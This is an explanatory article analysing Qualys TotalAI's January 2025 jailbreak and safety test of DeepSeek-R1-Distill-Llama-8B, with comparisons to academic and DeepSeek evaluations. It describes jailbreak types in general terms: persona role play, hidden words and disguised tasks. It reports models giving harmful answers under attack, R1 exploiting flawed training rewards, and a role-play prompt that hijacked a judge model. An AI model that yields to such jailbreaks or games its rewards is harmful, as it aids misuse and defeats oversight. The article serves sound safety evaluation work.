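# Qualys TotalAI's January 2025 security test of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model

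## The tested model, the company that tested it and the terms needed

On 31 January 2025, the American security company Qualys published a safety test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, reported that the model failed 61% of 891 tests that used direct questions and 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts, which use prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

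The model that Qualys tested (from here on, the 8B model) has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek's flagship, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion. DeepSeek made the 8B model by a different method and from a different starting point, and the meaning of the two percentages depends mostly on that difference. Bachwani names the 8B model in the body of the post, but the headline has only the name "DeepSeek" and the line below it refers to the company's "flagship reasoning model", so a reader who stops there will think Qualys tested DeepSeek-R1.

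### DeepSeek-R1 and its small relatives

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps in which it tries approaches, checks them and backtracks. The best-known reasoning model at the time was OpenAI's o1. In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, and the benchmark scores support this claim for mathematics. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for high-school students, R1 solved 79.8% and o1 79.2%. DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and run it without going through DeepSeek's website.

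DeepSeek's free model matched o1, and it became front-page news because DeepSeek said that its assistant ran at a fraction of the cost of established services. On Monday 27 January investors around the world sold technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, as Dawn reported in *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). By that day DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Qualys published its post four days later.

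Few people could run R1 themselves. The programmer Simon Willison tried the new models on release day. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, Willison (2025) put the full model at around 650 gigabytes, while his own computer could handle about 50. He was able to run the 8B model, which was a download of about 8.5 gigabytes in compressed form. It is one of six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

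Willison also noticed that the names were getting mixed up. Ollama, a program for running language models at home, listed the smaller models as different sizes of "deepseek-r1", so a user who asked for the 14-billion-parameter size got a retrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. In the post, Bachwani makes a similar slip by attributing the 8B model's failures to "DeepSeek R1".

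### How DeepSeek made the 8B model

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes DeepSeek's version. The order of the steps matters a good deal for safety. The first step was training R1 itself, which had four stages.

1. The researchers took a general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
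2. They applied reinforcement learning. In this method the model produces many answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and training shifts the model towards the high scorers. At this stage the score depended mainly on whether the answer to a mathematical, coding or logical problem was right.
3. They used the resulting model to produce training material. For each prompt they sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, partly from the data that had trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Then they fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
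4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, and here a safety reward came in for the first time.

To build that reward, the team assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scores each response, including the chain of reasoning as well as the final answer. Even R1 received this training only briefly. The final round lasted 1,700 steps, and the rewards for helpfulness and safety applied only in the last 400, because Guo and colleagues found that the model began to exploit flaws in such rewards if training went on longer.

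The 8B model had none of this. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models (Llama is the model family of the American company Meta) on the 800,000 samples from the third stage, going through the set two or three times. It did not add a reinforcement learning stage. Guo and colleagues write that one could have improved the small models substantially, but they wanted to show what distillation could do alone. Distillation greatly improved the models' reasoning. The 8B model solved 50.4% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

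Fine-tuning of this sort is pure imitation. For a prompt $x$ and a stored answer made up of the word fragments $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss $L$ falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the next fragment of the stored answer, and it has no term for harm. A model trained this way learns to refuse dangerous requests only to the extent that its examples show refusals, or something close enough to generalise from. Roughly three quarters of DeepSeek's samples are mathematics or code, and the researchers chose the reasoning samples for correctness and legibility. They do not list refusals among the kinds of general material they added, although the data they reused from V3 may well contain some.

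DeepSeek usually describes the 800,000 samples as R1's output, but according to the more exact account in the training appendix, the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) at the end of the second stage. The 8B model therefore learned to reason from a version of R1 that had not yet been trained with the safety reward. It most resembles the intermediate model from the third stage, which was also a base model fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples. DeepSeek then gave that intermediate model safety training to produce R1, but did not give the 8B model this training.

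### Which Llama DeepSeek started from

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B in two versions. The base version has only been pre-trained, meaning it has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. The Instruct version was trained further to behave as an assistant, which included learning to refuse harmful requests. Sources disagree about which version DeepSeek used.

Sources differ on whether the distilled 8B model was made from the base or the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek* (Xu, Gardiner and Belguith, 2025), a University of Bristol study, gives the base version. NVIDIA distributes its own package of the model, and the model card, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists "Llama3.1-8B-Instruct" as the starting model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the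 telecoms company China Unicom, gives Instruct versions for all six distilled models. Microsoft sells access to the NVIDIA package, but its Azure catalogue entry, *Deepseek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-NIM-microservice*, lists Llama-3.1-8B without "Instruct".

DeepSeek trained the model, so its own documents settle which Llama model it started from. DeepSeek's model card lists Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, and the card's licence note states that the 8B model derives from "Llama3.1-8B-Base". The training appendix of Guo and colleagues agrees. Both documents list Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for the 70-billion-parameter model, so DeepSeek included "Instruct" where it applied and did not omit it from the 8B model's entry by oversight. NVIDIA's card and the China Unicom study are wrong about the 8B model's starting point.

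The error changes how one reads any safety score for the 8B model. DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama, which lacked the safety training Meta gave the Instruct version, so a high failure rate does not suggest that distillation weakened that training. The 8B model's refusals, of which Xu and colleagues recorded plenty, come from the 800,000 samples or from Llama's pre-training text. Comparing the 8B model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is still worthwhile, because someone choosing a small model to install might well be choosing between those two. But the comparison is between Meta's further training and DeepSeek's, while Zhang and colleagues present it as the same model before and after distillation. By DeepSeek's table, that description fits only one of their six pairs, the 70-billion-parameter one.

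### Qualys and TotalAI

Qualys sells security software to companies and says it has more than 10,000 subscription customers. Its main business is vulnerability management, which means scanning a customer's computers for known weaknesses, ranking them by risk and helping to fix them. *Qualys, Inc*, an edgar.tools profile based on the company's filings with the US securities regulator, lists vulnerability management first among the company's products and gives its 2025 revenue as $669 million.

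TotalAI extends this business to artificial intelligence. Qualys announced it on 5 August 2024 (Qualys, 2024), and *Secure Your Generative Investments* (Petrocelli, 2024), a December post on the company's blog, described it as generally available. One half of the product, which is close to Qualys's existing work, finds the AI software and hardware in a customer's network and checks them against more than 1,000 known weaknesses. The other half, which was newer for the company, sends prompts to a language model to look for bias, leaks of private data and openness to jailbreaks. Qualys used this second half on the 8B model about two months after the product went on general sale. Bachwani's post about the test ends by offering readers a demonstration and a 30-day trial. Qualys has since added testing of models still in development, as Computer Weekly reported in *Qualys expands TotalAI to shore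 up AI & LLM model risk*.

### Terms for reading the results

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that a model's safety training should make it refuse. In a common kind, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Qualys contrasts its jailbreaks with its Knowledge Base (KB) tests, which are direct questions in 16 risk categories.

The two sets total 1,776 tests. Reading that many answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that marks another model's answers as acceptable or not. Guo and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o sort R1's answers into safe, unsafe and refused. Bachwani mentions Qualys's own "Judge LLM" but gives no details of the model behind it.

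The failure rate is the share of tests in which the judge marks the answer as unacceptable:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{answers marked unacceptable}}{\text{all tests}}$$

The model failed 58% of Qualys's 885 jailbreak attempts, or about 513. For jailbreaks, the failure rate is the same as what Xu and colleagues call the attack success rate, because the model fails a test whenever an attack succeeds. The rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as unacceptable. Qualys's categories range from violence to profanity and misleading legal advice, so a model can fail a KB test without giving a dangerous answer.

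A baseline is another model put through the same test for comparison. Xu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size, on the same 100 prompts as the 8B model. Bachwani's post has no baseline. Petrocelli wrote two months before the post that 20% of jailbreak attempts on language models succeed, but that figure can't show that the 8B model is nearly three times as weak as usual. Petrocelli does not identify the models or prompts behind it, and a different set of prompts could raise or lower it considerably.

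A risk control system is a filter outside the model that checks conversations and blocks or withdraws unsafe answers. DeepSeek runs one on its official service. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as violating them. DeepSeek's website runs R1 with this filter, but a company that downloads the 8B model gets only the parameters. Guo and colleagues advise developers who build services on DeepSeek's open models to add a similar filter.

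## How Qualys tested the model and what it reported

Bachwani describes TotalAI's tests only briefly. Qualys engineers described them more fully in December 2024, when they wrote about how they had built TotalAI's scanner, which tests language models.

### How the scanner works

The engineers began in 2024 with a list of risks to language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security flaws. They compiled about 1,000 questions in at least 16 categories. They wrote some by hand, generated others with language models and took the rest from public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They then matched each question to OWASP's list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. This review cut the set to about 600.

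Qualys reported 891 KB assessments in the January test, nearly 300 more than that. It does not explain the difference. Qualys may have written new questions in the weeks between, or the scanner may run some questions more than once, in which case the test covers fewer distinct questions than the total suggests.

During a scan, TotalAI sends each question to the model under test and passes the answer to a judge model. For the judge, Qualys used well-known general-purpose models with written marking instructions. The engineers found this hard to get right. They wanted severity scores as consistent as those of CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, but the judge's scores varied. They also had to keep the question itself from affecting the score, because the judge might otherwise give a bad mark to a polite refusal if the question was about building a bomb. Qualys experimented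 with the wording of the instructions to fix both problems, but it does not report how often the finished judge agreed with a human reader.

The engineers collected more than 20 jailbreak methods from published research. They used only methods that need no second language model to help carry out the attack, for instance by rewriting a prompt until the jailbreak works. This made the scanner lighter and easier to install. It also means that a scan tests a model against fixed, public prompts, and a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

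### The direct questions

The term "knowledge base" in the KB test's name probably comes from Qualys's older business. *Explore the KnowledgeBase*, a Qualys help page for customers, uses the word for the company's catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The test does not attack a knowledge base in the usual AI sense, which is a store of documents that a chatbot searches before it answers.

The 16 categories cover three rather different kinds of problem.

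| Kind of problem | Qualys's categories |
|---|---|
| Harmful content | Controversial topics; harassment; hate speech and discrimination; illegal activities; profanity; self-harm; sexual content; unethical actions; violence and unsafe actions |
| Privacy | Privacy attacks; sensitive information disclosure |
| Quality and reliability | Factual inconsistencies; legal information; overreliance; misalignment; excessive agency |

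The 8B model failed 61% of the 891 tests, or about 544. Bachwani writes that it did worst in Misalignment and best in Sexual Content, but gives no figures for any of the 16 categories.

A model can fail the quality and reliability tests because it is weak, without being dangerous. If a model names the wrong court when asked who decided a case, its answer may count as misleading legal information, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. Small models make many such mistakes because they can store far fewer facts than large ones. DeepSeek warns users in its privacy policy not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output.

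The model did worst on misalignment, but that result is hard to interpret. AI safety researchers mostly use the word for a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bachwani defines it as "deviations from intended behaviors", which could also cover a model that misreads an instruction or goes off topic. Without sample questions, nobody outside Qualys can tell which of these the 8B model did.

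The model's weakness probably does not explain the whole 61% failure rate, though. Assuming Qualys spread its 891 tests evenly over the 16 categories, about 278 would fall in the five quality and reliability categories. Even if the model had failed all of those, it would still have failed about 266 of the other 613, or 43%. Some of those 266 failures could be swearing or one-sided answers about politics.

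The judge also gives each failed answer a severity rating, based on how direct the answer is and how much harm it could do. Bachwani mentions these ratings but does not publish them. The 61% failure rate counts all failed answers equally, whether they contain a swear word or working instructions for a weapon.

### The jailbreak attempts

In the second test, Qualys made 885 attempts using 18 types of jailbreak, and the model failed 58% of them. According to Bachwani, the answers included instructions for an explosive device, hateful website content aimed at particular groups, help with exploiting software flaws, and false medical information.

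Fifteen of the 18 attack types use a persona or a pretend mode in which the model's rules are supposedly switched off. Two hide the forbidden words so the model has to recover them, and one disguises the harmful request as an analysis task. The 58% figure therefore mostly measures how the model responds to role play. A model trained to resist role play could do much better on this test and still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

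Bachwani's post captions one example "incorrect and harmful content", which combines two different problems. Faulty instructions for making an explosive, for instance, show that the model did not refuse the request, but they are less useful to an attacker than correct ones. Bachwani does not say whether anyone at Qualys checked the dangerous answers for accuracy.

The model failed slightly more often on the direct questions than on the jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak is meant to make a model easier to misuse. This is probably because the two tests asked different things. The KB test includes legal and factual questions that a model can get wrong, while a jailbreak normally contains a request that the model should refuse. Qualys would have had to ask the same harmful questions with and without the jailbreaks to measure their effect. It may have done so, but the published figures do not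 allow that comparison.

Bachwani recommends putting real-time filters around the model, which is the same general idea as DeepSeek's risk control system. Qualys's engineers were more cautious in their December account, noting that such filters often rely on pattern matching and that attackers can get around them.

### How precise the percentages are

Even with a perfect judge, a test of a few hundred prompts gives only an estimate of how the model would do on other prompts of the same kind. If each attempt is independent of the rest, the usual 95% margin for a failure rate $p$ over $n$ attempts is

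$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{885}} \approx 0.033$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin for the KB test is nearly the same.

But the jailbreak attempts are probably not independent. If one persona prompt works on the model, it is likely to work with many different requests, and if the model sees through it, most of those attempts will fail together. Qualys does not publish success rates for the 18 types, so the size of this effect is unknown. As an illustration, suppose that the rates vary between types with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would mean that some types nearly always work and others seldom do. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the 18 types then matter more than the 885 attempts:

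$$1.96 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{18}} \approx 0.14$$

That is a margin of about 14 points, so a different set of 18 similar jailbreaks could easily have given 45% or 70%. The narrower margin still applies for a reader who only wants to know how the model does against these 18. Neither margin accounts for the makeup of the list. Qualys did not pick its jailbreaks at random from all known methods, and most are variations on one idea.

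### What errors by the judge could do

A judge model can make two kinds of error: it can miss a bad answer, and it can flag a good one. Let $t$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of bad answers that the judge catches and $w$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The failure rate $f$ that the tester observes is then

$$f = s\,t + w\,(1-t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{f-w}{s-w}$$

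Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians have applied to medical screening tests since the 1970s. (They write it for the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same.)

Suppose Qualys's judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 40% of good ones. An observed rate of 61% then means a true rate of

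$$t = \frac{0.61-0.40}{0.90-0.40} = 0.42$$

The model would have given about 374 bad answers and 517 good ones. The judge would have flagged 337 of the bad answers and 207 of the good ones, which adds up to the 544 failures that Qualys reported. More than a third of those failures would be mistakes by the judge.

These error rates are invented, and other rates would shift the estimate in the other direction. A lenient judge that catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly flags only 5% of good ones would turn a true rate of 86% into the same 61%. The result depends heavily on the judge's two error rates, which Qualys has not published. Its engineers had trouble with the judge weighing the question, which is a reason to suspect false alarms in particular. However, they describe this as a problem with severity scores, and it may not have affected whether an answer passed or failed.

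For *LLM as a Judge*, Burton, Shala and Das of the security company Trend Micro labelled more than 800 attack attempts by hand and compared several judge models' verdicts with those labels. The judges did well when the answer itself contained everything they needed, as with malicious code, but badly when they needed outside facts. In one case a DeepSeek-R1 model recommended a Python software package that does not exist, and GPT-4, as the judge, did not notice. Judging Qualys's category of factual inconsistencies also requires outside facts, so a judge working from memory could miss errors there.

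Burton and colleagues also found that an attack on a model can affect the judge. They sent an encoded role-playing prompt to a Llama model, which decoded and repeated it but did not follow it. The judge, another Llama model, read the repeated text and started playing the role instead of marking the answer. Qualys's test consisted largely of role-playing prompts, but nothing in its publications suggests that this happened there.

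Checking a judge takes a modest amount of work. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-labelled answers narrow the uncertainty range to less than 10 points from end to end. The labels should come from the model under test, because a judge's accuracy can vary from model to model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on biology questions with Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Fiedler recommends publishing this index alongside any judged result. The index is also the denominator $s-w$ in the formula above, so when it is close to zero, the correction is unreliable because a small error in $f$ becomes a very large one in $t$.

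### What Qualys did not publish

Several details that a reader would need in order to check or repeat the test are missing from Bachwani's post:

- the prompts, apart from what the examples show
- the judge model, its instructions and its accuracy
- the number of tests and the failure rate for each KB category and each jailbreak type
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance there is in the model's choice of words, and whether Qualys asked any question more than once
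- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company can place before every conversation and that can make a model more careful
- whether the judge read the model's chain of reasoning or only its final answer
- a baseline

Whether the judge evaluated the reasoning matters particularly for this model, because it may go through dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse. Such a response would fail if the judge evaluated all of it, but pass if the judge evaluated only the final answer.

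Bachwani also does not say where Qualys ran the 8B model, or with what settings. Qualys probably used Hugging Face or AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. According to Qualys' *TotalAI Release 1.2* (2025), the notes for a March 2025 update, TotalAI had until then supported models on those two platforms.

Qualys has since published two statistics about other models, but neither can serve as the missing baseline. Zubair's *GenAI*, a set of slides for a 2025 Qualys conference, reports that 91% of the language models the company had tested were vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into a model's input. Zubair's *Scale AI Securely with Qualys TotalAI's Streamlined Onboarding, Deeper Risk Detection*, a post from December 2025, says only that most of the tested models showed some weakness of this kind. Both statistics are shares of models, while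 the 58% is a share of attempts on one model, so a model that failed against one attack in a hundred might well be counted in the 91%.

TotalAI's reports now contain much of what the post lacks. Qualys added pass and fail percentages by type of attack in October 2025 (*TotalAI Release 1.6*, 2025). In May 2026 it added, for every question, the prompt, the model's answer, the result and the reason for the result (*TotalAI Release 1.7*, 2026). Unlike readers of Bachwani's post, which Qualys last updated on 2 February 2025, a customer who scans the 8B model today can therefore read its answers and check the judge's verdicts.

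### The parts of the post about DeepSeek's online service

Qualys did not later correct the impression that it had tested DeepSeek's flagship model. Zubair's conference slides include the sentence "DeepSeek failed over half of the Jailbreak tests" and do not mention that the model was distilled.

About a third of the post concerns DeepSeek's handling of user data rather than the test. The problems Bachwani raises there were real and recent. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stores user data in China. On 30 January, the day before Qualys published its post, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data, as Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes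 a definitive limitation on the processing*, a law firm's commentary on the order, adds that the authority treated storing data in China as a breach of European data protection rules.

Bachwani also mentions a data exposure. The cloud security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz's researchers found it within minutes and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access. Fortune (2025) dates Wiz's announcement to Wednesday, 29 January.

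These privacy problems concern the service that DeepSeek runs on its own computers. A company that downloads the 8B model and runs it on its own machines does not send its conversations to DeepSeek, so an open database there cannot expose them. Bachwani writes that the legal problems "mainly affect organizations using DeepSeek's hosted models" and that running the model locally reduces them, but the paragraph on the exposed database has no such caveat. The post therefore combines test results for a model that people run themselves with privacy problems of a service that runs a different, much larger one. A reader deciding whether to use one of them needs only the part of the post that covers it.

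### Later versions of TotalAI

Qualys has changed its tests so much since January 2025 that a later score for another model cannot serve as a baseline for the 8B model. The March 2025 update added ten jailbreak types. In April, Modasiya's *Guard Against GenAI and LLM Risks from Development to Deployment* reported more than 38 attack scenarios, about twice the number of jailbreak types Qualys had used on the 8B model. The October 2025 update added five more jailbreaks and new tests for leaks of sensitive information, and the May 2026 update added another seven jailbreaks. In September 2026, Qualys' *TotalAI Release 2.0* announced 60 checks under the heading of vector embedding, a technique for searching stored documents by meaning. Several of these checks do target the kind of document store that the name "KB test" might suggest.

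Two scans with the same version can also differ. Since March 2025, customers have had to choose the tests for each scan in a settings file that Qualys calls an option profile. A fair comparison with the 8B model would require scanning both models with the same version and profile.

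## What researchers and DeepSeek measured on the same family of models

Academic researchers began testing the 8B model within weeks of its release. They measured failure rates from 2% to 66%, and the lowest is far below any rate Qualys reported.

### The 8B model on harmful requests

The lowest figure comes from a February 2025 study by Xu and colleagues at the University of Bristol. They picked 100 harmful requests at random from six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and chemical or biological harm. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 2% of them and Mistral-7B to 8%. The researchers had at first also used Mistral-7B to judge the answers, but it missed many harmful ones, so they read all the outputs themselves. The 8B model's two harmful answers both responded to requests for chemical preparation steps, and both included safety warnings.

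The test used only 100 prompts, and the two models gave ten harmful answers in total, so the gap between them could be partly chance. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, still far below 61%.

Two other teams got much higher figures with StrongREJECT, a public set of about 310 requests that a model should refuse. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found 53.4% of the 8B model's responses unsafe. It also found 51.2% unsafe on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks modelled on real users' tactics. The team used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge after comparing four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama-Guard agreed with the labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a simple search for refusal phrases. The team had dropped another 88 responses as too ambiguous to label,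 so Llama-Guard is probably less accurate on borderline cases.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with the request. The 8B model averaged 0.36 on StrongREJECT's plain requests. The averages rose to 0.71 and 0.63 when the team applied two jailbreak methods to the same requests, so the increases are due to the jailbreaks.

The same team also counted how often the model fully complied with harmful prompts from XSTest, a set researchers wrote for safety testing, and WildChat, a set taken from real conversations with ChatGPT.

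| Test of the 8B model | Prompts | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 direct requests | Harmful answer, judged by people | 2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 310 direct requests (StrongREJECT) | Unsafe response, judged by Llama-Guard | 53.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 250 jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Unsafe response, judged by Llama-Guard | 51.2% |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | 200 direct requests (XSTest) | Full compliance | 66.0% |
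| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | 254 real users' requests (WildChat) | Full compliance | 44.4% |
| Qualys | 891 direct questions | Unacceptable answer, judged by an unnamed model | 61% |
| Qualys | 885 jailbreaks | Unacceptable answer, judged by an unnamed model | 58% |

Qualys's jailbreak figure is within 7 points of the one from Jiang and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different judge, which gives it some support. But such results can vary a good deal between teams even when the model and the prompt collections are the same. For DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, Jiang and colleagues found 63.6% of responses unsafe on StrongREJECT and 50.4% on WildJailbreak. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports 66.0% and 64.4%, a difference of 2.4 points on StrongREJECT and 14 on WildJailbreak.

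### Why 2% and 61% can both hold

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". Comparing the Bristol team's 2% with Qualys's 61% is a good example.

Xu and colleagues asked only for harmful things, while some of Qualys's direct questions tested the model's knowledge. This difference can't fully explain the results, because StrongREJECT also consists of harmful requests, and the 8B model failed more than half of them.

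A second difference is whether the judge reads the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that the 8B model sometimes wrote out harmful material while reasoning and then refused. They called this a security risk but did not count it as a failure. Jiang and colleagues did count it, and they also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. In their pooled results for DeepSeek's distilled models and R1 on StrongREJECT, 58.9% of responses had unsafe material somewhere, and 36.5% had it in the final answer.

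DeepSeek found a similar effect in R1. On HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 58.0% for safety when the judge evaluated only the answer and 35.0% when it evaluated the reasoning as well. Qualys's judge may have evaluated the answers alone or the reasoning too, and this choice could change the score by 20 points or more.

Judges also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on the same answers from three small models. For jailbreaks that translate a request into a less common language, the success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of these answers from one model and found that 31 merely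 translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts matters too. Jiang and colleagues gave the 8B model 60 of the StrongREJECT requests five times each. On average, 47.7% of its responses were safe, but only 18.3% of the requests got five safe responses in a row. If every response had been an independent draw with the same odds, the share would have been even lower:

$$0.477^5 \approx 0.025$$

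The model therefore refuses some requests quite reliably but responds unpredictably to many others. Any single-attempt figure understates how often a user who can repeat a request will get an unsafe response.

These differences make the two figures compatible, but the Bristol result of 2% is still low for a test of plainly harmful requests. Even the stricter count of final answers alone is much higher, at 36.5% across the model family. The Bristol prompts may have been easier to recognise as harmful, or the human readers may have been more lenient than Llama-Guard. Nobody has had the same judge score both sets of answers, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 2% is a reasonable estimate of how often a person would find the final answer harmful on that set of requests, but it does not show that the model is safe in general.

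### The distilled models in Chinese

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom tested all six distilled models on a Chinese safety benchmark, alongside the six models they took to be the starting points. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, the 8B model got 76.5% right, compared with 69.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On risky questions that the models had to answer in their own words, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 3.0% and the Llama model to 3.7%. The published percentages fit a set of 463 questions, so the 8B model probably gave 14 harmful answers and the Llama model 17.

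Most of the 8B model's gain in the multiple-choice part came from one of the five subject areas, infringement of other people's rights, where it scored 85.1% and the Llama model scored 51.0%. It did slightly worse than the Llama model in three of the other four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's 800,000 samples made up for Llama's limited training in Chinese. If so, the model may have improved mainly at reading Chinese rather than at recognising danger.

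Four of the six distilled models were worse at identifying risk than the models the team paired them with. The largest drop in accuracy was in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, from 91.6% to 81.9%. Yet in four of the six pairs, the distilled model gave fewer harmful answers. In the 70-billion-parameter pair, the only true before-and-after comparison, accuracy at identifying risk fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, while harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. A test of whether a model can classify risky content is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will produce it.

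### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report on the full R1, but not on the distilled models. The team wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. An answer counted as safe only if it engaged with the question and warned about the risk, and flat refusals were counted separately. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human assessors more than 95% of the time.

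For the jailbreak test, the team combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the risk control system | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the risk control system | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
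| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Jailbreaks more than tripled R1's share of unsafe answers, to 85.9% without its filter. No other model in the test came close, but the comparison with commercial rivals is not quite fair because, according to the report, the results for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. The figure for o1 is therefore better compared with R1's 4.3% with its filter on. V3 is a better comparison for R1 without the filter, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and tested both that way. R1 gave more than twice as many unsafe answers to jailbreaks as V3 did.

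The risk control system blocked about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks, and rejections rose from 1.9% to 87.3% of all responses. V3, which reviews the answers, itself gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the jailbreaks. It seems much easier for a model to recognise a harmful answer in a conversation it is reviewing than to avoid writing one.

All the questions in this test were about risky subjects, so the test does not measure how often the filter would block harmless questions. The filter can miss a conversation that contains none of its keywords.

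DeepSeek's figures support the general point of Qualys's jailbreak test, that these models are easy to jailbreak without a filter. But the figures don't show how often the 8B model fails, because R1 is more than 80 times larger and had safety training that the 8B model did not. There is also no simple way to adjust for size, because researchers disagree about its effect. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's larger models were generally safer, while *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that attacks generally succeeded more often as the models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

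Jiang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the two models because they gave both the same tests. On StrongREJECT's direct requests, 15.3% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 53.4% of the 8B model's. The gap was smaller on WildJailbreak, at 37.2% for R1 and 51.2% for the 8B model. This pattern roughly fits the idea that R1's safety training taught it to refuse plain requests but did less against disguised ones, although R1's size may also have helped. DeepSeek's own jailbreak result for R1 was nearly 49 percentage points higher than the 37.2% on WildJailbreak, so the choice of jailbreaks and judge can matter more than which of the two models is tested.

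### Whether distillation weakens safety

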